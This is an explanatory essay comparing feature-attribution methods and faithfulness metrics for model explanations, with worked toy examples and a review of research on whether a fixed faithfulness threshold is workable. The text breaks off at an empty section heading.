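# Should explanation methods meet a fixed faithfulness threshold, or serve as debugging tools with known limitations?

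## What attribution methods claim and how faithfulness is tested

An attribution method scores how much each feature of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) contributed to a trained model's output. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Developers use attributions to debug models, and a doctor might see one next to a model's diagnosis. Dozens of methods exist, and many are known to give misleading scores on at least one model or input.

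Whether an engineer can use a heat map from a method with a known failure of this sort depends partly on what she is looking for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) deliberately put several kinds of fault into image classifiers. When every bird in the training data stood against sky and every dog against bamboo, the maps put weight on the background, which the model had learned to rely on. When the fault was a wrong label on a training image, the maps looked much the same as they did with the right label. So a map that helps her catch a model's reliance on the background could be useless for finding wrong labels.

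When an attribution map looks odd, the fault may lie in the model or in the method. If the map for a dog photo highlights the grass, either the model relies on grass or the method has put the weight in the wrong place. A user who could trust the method would know that the model relies on grass. But Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a faulty model from a faulty method.

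### How five methods produce their scores

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of an investor's future capital, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts held in two investments. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which tells the investor that the next unit of money would add more in the second investment. The product gives the amount each holding adds to the total. If the investor holds 1,000 in the first and 50 in the second, these amounts are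 1,050 and 500, so the first investment ranks higher.

Gradients are misleading where the function is flat. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is about 0.034. Both the gradient and gradient times input therefore make $x$ look nearly irrelevant there, even though it is the only feature.

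Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, is a repair for this. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

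Here $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained. The attributions always add up to $s(x) - s(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In the flat example, the method recovers the full 0.993.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass, the computation that produces a neural network's gradients. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. In the ordinary backward pass, a ReLU that output zero on the way forward blocks the signal. Guided Backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative on the way back, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) introduced this rule to get cleaner pictures of what a network's higher layers had learned, and it does produce them. But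 the resulting numbers are no longer derivatives of the model's function, so it's hard to say what a score of 0.4 on a pixel means for the output. Sarpong and Commey compare methods on nine mathematical properties, and Guided Backpropagation satisfies none of them unconditionally.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which needs no access to the model's internals. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance with some words missing, and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear model with few terms to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients are the attribution scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in the fit itself.

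*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value from game theory. The calculation starts with all features absent and adds them one at a time. It credits each feature with the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ combinations to evaluate, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so most versions of SHAP approximate the Shapley value. The user also has to choose how to represent an absent feature, usually with a value from a baseline or from other data.

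### A model with two correct attributions

A model with two features is enough to show why these methods can disagree without any of them containing an error. Let the score be

$$s = 2a + ab$$

and explain the output at $a = b = 1$, with a baseline of 0 for both features. The score is 3 at the input and 0 at the baseline.

The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2 + b$, which is 3 at this input, and the gradient with respect to $b$ is $a$, which is 1. Both features equal 1, so multiplying by the input changes nothing, and gradient times input is (3, 1). Removing only $a$ lowers the score from 3 to 0, and removing only $b$ lowers it from 3 to 2. The attributions match these drops of 3 and 1 exactly, but they sum to 4, while the score is only 3.

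Integrated Gradients raises both features together from 0 to 1. When both equal $\alpha$, the gradients are $2 + \alpha$ for $a$ and $\alpha$ for $b$, which average 2.5 and 0.5 over the path. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which they can be added. If $a$ is added first, it contributes 2 and $b$ then contributes 1. If $b$ is added first, it contributes 0 and $a$ then contributes 3. The averages are again 2.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

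| | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop when the feature alone goes | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The cause is the term $ab$, which adds one unit to the score only when both features are present. Removing either feature removes that unit, so one-at-a-time removal counts it twice. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give half of it to each feature. If the engineer wants to know the effect of switching off only $b$, the right number is 1. If she wants to divide the 3 units of score among the features with nothing left over, 0.5 is a right number for $b$, not 1.

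LIME's scores fall somewhere between. They are (2.5, 0.5) when LIME is fitted to the four combinations of present and absent features, with all four counting equally and no penalty for extra terms. The scores move towards (3, 1) as the combinations further from the input count for less.

The agreements in the table partly depend on the choice of model. Gradient times input matches the drops because $s$ is linear in each feature separately, unlike the function $1 - e^{-5x}$. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value also differ on other functions. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ while the Shapley value gives each feature one half, and they call preferring either result somewhat subjective. The choice of baseline also affects the attributions. In the model above, if the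 baseline has $a = 0$ but $b = 1$, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 0), since only $a$ has changed.

Sundararajan and colleagues sought axioms that would pick out a single correct attribution method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they offer four sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of methods. This is a reason to use Integrated Gradients if one wants the properties the axioms describe, but not if one wants the drop from removing one feature, since that quantity doesn't satisfy completeness and doesn't need to.

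### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately represents how the model behaves or reaches its output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case here.

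Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model made its decision.

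Judging a map by its plausibility can also make a correct map look wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photo of a cabbage butterfly for which Integrated Gradients marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may well use the leaf, but a score that counts how much of the map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the butterfly would be lower because of those pixels, since it measures agreement with the person who drew the box. For similar reasons, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one.

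Definitions of faithfulness vary. Jacovi and Goldberg refer to the model's "true reasoning process", whereas *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) refers to the model's behaviour for a particular input. Behaviour is easier to test because one can change the input and observe the output, as the common metrics do.

### Measuring faithfulness

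Nobody has a list of true attributions to compare against, so a faithfulness metric turns the explanation into a prediction about the model and checks the prediction. Let $R$ be a set of features that an explanation picks out as important, for example the five words with the highest scores. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with those features removed and $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features kept. Two metrics, both first proposed for text models, are

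$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing features that matter lowers the score. Sufficiency should be low, because the score hardly falls when the features that are kept are enough by themselves. In the two-feature model, selecting $a$ gives a comprehensiveness of 3 and a sufficiency of 1, and selecting $b$ gives 1 and 3, so $a$ is the better choice on both measures. The attributions (3, 1) and (2.5, 0.5) both rank $a$ first. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend only on which features are selected, so they can't distinguish between these two attributions.

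Infidelity uses the numbers themselves. Draw a change $I$ to the input from some distribution that the tester has chosen. The attribution vector $\phi$ predicts that subtracting $I$ will lower the score by $\phi^\top I$, the sum of each feature's attribution times the amount removed. Write $D(I)$ for the drop that really occurs, which is $s(x)$ minus the score of the changed input. Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the drop and the prediction:

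$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(D(I) - \phi^\top I\right)^2\right]$$

Lower infidelity is better, and the choice of $I$ determines which claim an attribution is tested on. If the tester removes $a$ half the time and $b$ the other half, (3, 1) has an infidelity of 0 and (2.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0.25. If the tester always removes both together, (3, 1) predicts a drop of 4 where the real drop is 3, so its infidelity is 1, while (2.5, 0.5) has an infidelity of 0.

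All three metrics also involve running the model on unnatural inputs, such as sentences with missing words. The score may drop because the training data contained nothing similar, in which case the drop is weak evidence about the features. Sundararajan and colleagues make this point about images with scrambled pixels.

Two other common measures in this literature compare one attribution with another. The structural similarity index (SSIM) measures how alike two images look by comparing brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, with 1 for identical images. Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two attributions rank the features, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Adebayo and colleagues use both. Neither measure uses the model, so two maps can score high without either being faithful. The attributions (3, 1) and (2.5, 0.5), for example, have a rank correlation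 of 1 whatever the model computes. The way researchers apply these measures can also matter a good deal. *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an early study that relied on visual similarity and rank correlation, argued that such choices lay behind the study's results for Integrated Gradients.

### What a threshold could be

A faithfulness threshold might mean a cut-off on a metric, such as rejecting any attribution with an infidelity above 0.1. In the two-feature model, (3, 1) passes and (2.5, 0.5) fails when the tester removes one feature at a time, but the results reverse when the tester removes both. Setting a cut-off therefore requires choosing a metric, a way of changing inputs and a number, and different metrics can rank the same explanations differently.

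A threshold can also be a pass-or-fail test. The best-known one is the model randomization test, which replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. Sarpong and Commey class it as necessary but not sufficient: failing counts against a method, but a method that passes may still be uninformative.

The word can also refer to a standard set for one use. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution alone doesn't determine what is being claimed about the model. One can read the same vector as a forecast of how the score will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of a few features, so in their view the explanation's purpose has to determine which reading to test and what to compare it against. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a way to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" for a given model, task or region of inputs even if it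 fails elsewhere. Such a standard can be strict, and can include a cut-off or a test, but unlike a fixed threshold, it doesn't automatically apply to other uses.

One position is that nobody should rely on an attribution method until it meets a faithfulness standard that is set in advance and is the same for every use. The other is that people may look for faults in a model using a method that meets no such standard, as long as they know and state where the method fails.

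## The case for a fixed standard of faithfulness

Nobody can show that an attribution is wrong without a definition of a correct one. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues make this their main argument for a standard in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), using LIME as an example. Ribeiro and colleagues specified how to compute LIME's scores but not which features a correct explanation would highlight, so a feature's importance is defined as whatever score LIME gives it. An engineer who thinks that LIME has highlighted the wrong word therefore has no correct answer to compare it with.

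Faithfulness also has to be defined before methods are tested. Haufe and colleagues note that faithfulness metrics rank methods inconsistently, and that developers could therefore choose the metric on which their own method does best. Agreeing on a standard beforehand would remove that choice. Sanity checks could serve as a minimum standard, but Haufe and colleagues propose a different one, the statistical association property. A method has this property if every feature to which it gives a significantly non-zero score is statistically associated with the target, the quantity the model learned to predict. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all lack it.

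### A high score for a feature unrelated to the target

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a quantity $y$ from two measurements. The first is $y$ plus some noise $n$, and the second is the noise alone:

$$x_1 = y + n, \qquad x_2 = n$$

The noise is independent of $y$, so $x_2$ by itself is useless for estimating $y$. But the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which subtracts the noise and recovers $y$ exactly. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. (Haufe and colleagues write the example with the opposite sign for $x_2$, which makes no difference here.)

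For a patient with $y = 2$ and $n = 5$, the measurements are 7 and 5, and the model's output is 2. With a baseline of 0 for both features, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value all give (7, −5). *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) works out the scores of common methods for a similar two-feature problem to find which give the suppressor a non-zero score.

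The scores (7, −5) are faithful to the model. Setting $x_2$ to 0 raises the output from 2 to 7, matching the score of −5, and because the model is linear, the infidelity is 0 however the tester changes the input. Haufe and colleagues accept this, and point out that metrics based on removing features would rate a high score for $x_2$ as faithful, since the model predicts worse without it. So the example shows that people can draw a wrong conclusion about the data from a correct report of the model. A doctor might conclude that $x_2$ is a sign of the illness. If she knows that it isn't, she might wrongly decide that the model is untrustworthy, a mistake that *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes.

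In one sense, 0 would also be the right score for $x_2$. If the noise itself rises from 5 to 6, $x_1$ rises to 8 and $x_2$ to 6, so the output stays at 2. For this reason, Haufe and colleagues question whether the model "uses" $x_2$ at all. But if a tester overwrites $x_2$ with 6 and leaves $x_1$ at 7, the output falls to 1. A standard has to specify which of these two changes an attribution should predict.

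Haufe and colleagues give a more realistic example of a suppressor. They imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model might use age to adjust the blood pressure reading. They also analyse a classification problem in which $x_1$ is informative, $x_2$ is unrelated to the class, and the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. The best linear model gives $x_2$ a weight of $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight of $x_1$, where $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and twice as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the weight of $x_2$ is 1.6 times as large as that of $x_1$, with the opposite sign.

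This problem affects engineers looking for faults as well as doctors. If a hiring model's attributions give gender a high score, the model may be favouring one gender, or it may be subtracting the effect of gender from some other feature. Engineers can't tell which from the score alone. If they respond by deleting the feature, they could make the model worse in the second case. Likewise, if the hospital deleted $x_2$ and used $x_1$ alone, the output would include all the noise that the old model removed.

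Haufe and colleagues want researchers to start from what a user needs to know, state this as a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on synthetic data with known answers. An earlier method of Haufe's, Pattern, shows that one can build a method to meet a stated criterion. It relates a linear model to each feature separately and correctly gives the suppressor no importance. But a score of 0 for $x_2$ doesn't predict what happens when a tester overwrites $x_2$, so no single score can satisfy both the association criterion and the removal test in this example. Haufe and colleagues expect different uses to need different definitions of correctness, so they support a standard set in advance that can differ between uses.

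It isn't clear how often suppressors cause trouble outside constructed examples. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* concedes that their practical effect is hard to estimate and may vary considerably between fields.

### What happens when the right answer is known

Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone can read the weights, so it makes a good test for attribution methods. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) trained logistic regressions on three datasets and computed the rank correlation between the weights and each method's scores. LIME's average correlations were between 0.976 and 1.000. SHAP's were 0.166 for diabetes, −0.073 for forged banknotes and 0.272 for breast cancer, and Potyka and colleagues conclude that SHAP doesn't seem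 to capture the model's behaviour at all.

This conclusion is probably too strong, because SHAP doesn't try to report the weights. In a linear sum, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the distance between its value and the baseline, which is often the average. Consider the sum $2x_1 + x_2$, where both features average 1, at the input (0.5, 3):

| Quantity reported | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
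| Weight | 2 | 1 |
| Weight times value | 1 | 3 |
| Weight times distance from the average | −1 | 2 |

All three rows are correct, but the weights rank $x_1$ first and the other two rows rank $x_2$ first, much as the investor's two holdings changed places in the earlier example. Even exact Shapley values could therefore correlate poorly with the weights. Potyka and colleagues used an approximate version of SHAP, so sampling error may have lowered its results further.

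In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) took each feature's weight times its value as the correct explanation for logistic regression. They tested LIME, SHAP and a method based on shuffling feature values on 20 datasets and two kinds of model. The results for LIME and SHAP varied a lot, and their rank correlations with the correct explanation were sometimes small or negative. The shuffling method scored best on rank correlation, but LIME scored best on two other measures of similarity. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) used models that add up known terms, and took each term's contribution as the correct explanation. SHAP came closest to it, while LIME failed to explain a substantial portion of the synthetic models.

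LIME looks nearly perfect in one study and poor in another, and SHAP does the reverse. Each test gives a clear result once its designers state the right answer in advance, which supports that practice. But someone who wants a single standard for every use would have to explain why one of these answers should count and the others shouldn't.

Potyka and colleagues argue for a fixed standard of faithfulness. They require an attribution to predict the effect of small changes to the input, with an error that shrinks faster than the change. They prove that for smooth models, only the gradient satisfies this. The result is exact but applies to small changes. For the function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, the only score that meets their requirement is the gradient, 0.034, although setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output by 0.993.

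Writing down a definition can also show that a demand is impossible to meet. Potyka and colleagues describe a model whose output is lowest at $x = 0$ and rises on either side, so increasing $x$ from $-0.5$ first lowers the output and then raises it. No single score for $x$ can have the right sign over the whole range, so it would be unreasonable to reject a method for not providing one.

### Rudin's argument against surrogates

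In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining a complex model with a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it. A surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin argues that users who can't tell whether an explanation is correct can't know whether to trust it or the model behind it.

Higher agreement wouldn't be enough, because a surrogate can make the same predictions using different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that its own model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal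 history. She argues that ProPublica's surrogate couldn't establish which features COMPAS used, not that COMPAS is fair.

She concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly, and argues that using them often sacrifices little or no accuracy. A model with three rules about age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped her team more than switching algorithms did, because they exposed errors in the data. Most of this evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns. For images, she makes the weaker claim that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

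Her argument against surrogates goes too far when she writes that "explanations must be wrong" because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model. That is true of an explanation meant to replace the model, but many explanations are narrower. For example, "removing $b$ lowers the score by 1" is a true statement about $2a + ab$ that doesn't describe the whole model. A user can also detect some of the 10% by running the surrogate and the original on the same input and checking whether they agree. The COMPAS problem is harder, since matching predictions don't show that two models use the same features.

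Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, turn Rudin's point into a dilemma. If a surrogate is complete and faithful, the original model was already interpretable and nobody needs the surrogate. If it isn't, someone needs a further model to explain how the surrogate relates to the original, and so on without end. But measuring the surrogate's error stops the regress, because an engineer who knows that an explanation predicts the output to within 0.1 doesn't need a third model.

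Afroogh and colleagues want developers to stop giving end users post hoc explanations, which are explanations of a model made after its training. Instead, experts in each field would test and certify how well the model performs. They compare this to acetaminophen, which patients have taken safely for decades although scientists don't completely understand how it works. Certification would also be a standard set in advance, but for the model's performance, and they don't propose a threshold for the faithfulness of explanations. They still accept attribution methods as debugging aids for developers. Haufe is a co-author, although in his own paper he hopes for better explanation methods rather than an end to them.

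Interpretable models need testing too. Even with a model as simple as $x_1 - x_2$, a user could misread the weight on $x_2$. Haufe and colleagues raise this objection to the case for interpretable models, and they extend it to generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. Rudin herself says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and depends on the field. Calling a model "inherently interpretable" therefore doesn't establish which conclusions a user can safely draw from it, but researchers can test this.

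Rudin's proposal still has the clear advantage that a reader of $x_1 - x_2$ knows exactly what the model computes and doesn't have to wonder whether a second model describes it correctly. Rudin also separates understanding how a model works from understanding how the world works, and the suppressor example is a problem only for the second.

### Training a model to meet a standard

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) defined a standard of faithfulness and trained a language model to meet it. The last author, Julius Adebayo, also led the 2020 debugging tests on bird and dog photos. Their definition uses a specified family of interventions, such as hiding any one word of the input, and a tolerance $\xi$. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions.

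The first condition, agreement, is that the attribution must predict what each intervention does to the model's score for a given output word. If $\Delta$ is the real change in the score and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the attribution implies, then

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

Unlike infidelity, which is an average, this limit applies to each intervention in the family, so one large error is enough to fail.

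The second condition, validity, requires the model's training to have included interventions of this kind. This addresses the problem of unnatural inputs, such as sentences with missing words. Guide Labs' model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in hidden words, so a hidden word is a normal input for it.

The team also built agreement into the model. Near the end of its computation, Steerling-8B represents the text through a large set of concepts with readable labels. An output word's score is the sum of each concept's contribution and a remainder that the concepts don't account for. Deleting a concept's contribution lowers the score by exactly that amount. Because the score is a sum, the tolerance for these interventions is 0, and nobody has to choose it.

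Agreement is less straightforward for input words. Madsen and colleagues define a word's attribution as the drop in score when they hide that word. The attribution matches the real effect of hiding one word by definition, so testing words one at a time is trivial. The test becomes informative when it includes hiding several words together. In the model $2a + ab$, for example, the drops from removing each feature alone add up to more than the drop from removing both.

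Even with a tolerance of 0, people can misunderstand a concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labeled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The numbers would correctly predict the effect of deleting the concept, but its label would be misleading. Their definition of an inherently interpretable model therefore also requires that the labels be accurate and that the concepts account for a minimum fraction of the prediction, which someone also has to choose.

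To test their approach, Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of computing power. They measured, among other things, how accurately the models predicted concepts and how much of each prediction passed through the concepts instead of the remainder. These measures improved as the models grew. The researchers also studied whether people could make sense of the concepts. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of that of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

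Guide Labs has an interest in these results. The same team wrote the definition, built the model and ran the tests, and a standard that requires special training favours companies that offer it. The arithmetic behind the zero tolerance doesn't depend on who did it, but the evidence about labels would be more convincing if an outside group repeated the tests. The approach also offers limited help to a hospital that already has a classifier. Madsen and colleagues say that developers can apply the requirements when fine-tuning an existing model, but with weaker guarantees.

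### Choosing the tolerance

Where a tolerance of 0 isn't available, someone has to choose one, and the model limits how strict it can be. Take $2a + ab$ again, with three interventions: removing $a$, removing $b$ and removing both. The real drops are 3, 1 and 3. If an attribution's two scores are each within $\xi$ of the matching single drop, they add up to at least $4 - 2\xi$. To predict the joint drop to within $\xi$, they can add up to at most $3 + \xi$. Both conditions can hold only if $\xi$ is at least 1/3, a limit that the scores (2.67, 0.67) reach. A fixed tolerance of 0.1 would therefore reject every possible attribution for this model.

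The decision being explained could justify a particular threshold. Suppose a bank approves loans when the score is above 1.5, and an applicant with a score of 3 asks whether the bank would have approved her without feature $b$. The best attribution predicts a score of 2.33 without $b$. With a tolerance of 1/3, the real score must be between 2 and 2.67, so the answer is yes. If the bank's cut-off were 2.2, the same error would make the answer wrong, because the attribution would still predict approval but the real score without $b$ is 2.

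This suggests requiring the tolerance to be smaller than the distance between the predicted score and the cut-off. The rule could be the same for every such decision, even though the number would change. A bank could apply it, and a legal duty to give accurate reasons might be easier to enforce with it. But the rule needs a cut-off and a specific question about one input. An engineer who looks through saliency maps for signs that a classifier relies on the background has neither, so she can't use the rule to set a tolerance.

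## The case for using attribution as a debugging tool with stated limits

That engineer can still use a saliency map to decide what to test next. If the map for an X-ray highlights a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, she can cover the tag and see whether the prediction changes. If the highlight was misleading, she has wasted one test. It is worse if the model relies on the tag and the map doesn't highlight it, because she may never think to run the test.

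People who favour using attribution for debugging don't need a method to be faithful everywhere, and some argue that no method ever will be.

### Why strict faithfulness may be out of reach

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the usual tests of faithfulness, which they describe without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A researcher who accepts it can disprove a method's faithfulness by finding two models with the same predictions and different explanations. This test is doubtful when the models agree only on the available data. Suppose two measurements $a$ and $b$ are equal for every patient on record. The models $s = a$ and $s = b$ make identical predictions for these patients. A correct attribution gives all the credit to $a$ in the first model and to $b$ in the second, so the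 test would wrongly reject a method that produced it.

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Under this assumption, an explanation shouldn't change much when the input barely changes and the output stays the same. But the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ outputs 1 at both (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1), while its gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The gradient is correct in both cases, since only the smaller feature affects the output.

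The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Researchers rely on it when they remove the highest-scoring words and expect the prediction to change. The term $ab$ in the earlier model $2a + ab$ violates this assumption.

Jacovi and Goldberg observe that researchers mostly use these assumptions to construct counterexamples and declare methods unfaithful. They consider this unproductive because they expect every method to fail eventually. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information. By the pigeonhole principle (if there are more items than boxes, some box must hold at least two), the explanation will differ from the reasoning on some inputs. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" that nobody is likely to find.

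This argument rules out perfect faithfulness but still allows a threshold that tolerates some error. Rounding prices to the nearest dollar gives many different prices the same value, but the error is never more than 50 cents. Similarly, the scores (2.67, 0.67) predict every drop in $2a + ab$ to within 1/3. Showing that a fixed tolerance is unreasonable would require showing that errors are large for models people use, and the pigeonhole principle can't show that.

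Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, both across models and tasks and across regions of the input space. A method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. Similarly, gradient times input fails badly for $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$ but is nearly right at $x = 0.01$, where it gives 0.0476 and the real drop is 0.0488. An engineer could safely use it for small values of $x$ if she knew where it stopped working.

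Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, looked for such differences in text classifiers built on the language model Gemma-2b. They hid the 10% of words with the highest attribution scores and had a second language model, the editor, fill the gaps to change the classifier's label. If the label stayed the same, they hid another 10%, up to 50% in total. They took a lower percentage of hidden words as a sign of a more faithful attribution.

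Changing the label of a film review required hiding 33.5% of its words on average across three editors when words were ranked by the size of the gradient, and 45.0% when they were chosen at random. For news articles, the averages were 44.0% and 44.7%. The gradient therefore seems more useful for reviews than for news, but the editors may simply have been bad at rewriting news. Texts whose label never changed counted as 50%, the maximum, so failed edits would push both averages towards 50% however the words were chosen.

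### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) give a more serious reason for doubt in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They prove that any complete and linear method can fail to improve on random guessing for inferring a model's behaviour. A method is linear if the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems don't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete.

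One feature is enough to illustrate the problem. Consider two models at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. But at $x = 1$ the slope of $f$ is 1 and the slope of $g$ is −1, so a user can't learn from the attribution whether a small increase in $x$ would raise the output.

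The comparison with random guessing uses two rates. Sensitivity is how often the user detects a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is how often she correctly reports its absence in models that don't. Someone who ignores the model and answers "yes" with probability $p$ has sensitivity $p$ and specificity $1 - p$, which add up to 1. Any rule that uses only the attribution must treat $f$ and $g$ alike, so its two rates can't add up to more than 1 on this pair either.

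Bilodeau and colleagues calculate each rate for the model on which the rule does worst, so a method could work well on most models and still be no better than guessing by this measure. The result also depends on pairs like $f$ and $g$. The class of possible models has to be rich enough to contain both, which is easily true of neural networks. If the user knew that the model was linear, an attribution of 1 would tell her the slope. The baseline also has to lie outside the small region that the user is asking about, so that the models have room to differ in between.

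Later papers sometimes misreport the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although Integrated Gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can combine these properties with a faithfulness criterion, but they leave out the worst-case condition.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion that does apply to gradients. They start with the set of models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. They call an explanation informative if it narrows this set to a less complex one, measuring complexity by how well the models in a set can fit random labels. By this definition, a model's gradient at one point is uninformative if the user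 knows only that the model is differentiable. SHAP is also uninformative for decision trees of any depth.

Both methods become informative when the user knows more about the model, such as a limit on how steep and curved it is or on how deep a tree can be. In the example above, the slope of $g$ changes by 4 for each unit of $x$. If the user knew that the slope changed by less than 2 per unit, an attribution of 1 would guarantee a positive slope at $x = 1$. The slope averages 1 between the baseline and the input, so it couldn't fall to 0 by $x = 1$. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose facts like these, or report explanations for a whole region around the input.

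It is less clear how often trained models resemble the worst case. In tests by Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, Integrated Gradients and a sampling version of SHAP did about as well as choosing words at random. This fits the theorems but isn't good evidence for them. They averaged the gradient over only five points, and they rescaled the scores for two labels before subtracting one set from the other, so the final scores no longer satisfied completeness.

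Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) advise users to define the task concretely and then test it by running the model. In the example, raising $x$ to 1.1 changes the output to 1.1 for $f$ and 0.88 for $g$, so one more run is enough to answer the question.

An engineer who can test every input directly might not need attribution. For a table with 14 columns, she can change each column in turn. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and a fault may involve any group of them. She can't test every group, and a saliency map can help her choose which to test, even if she can't trust it as a description of the model.

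### From a highlight to a confirmed fault

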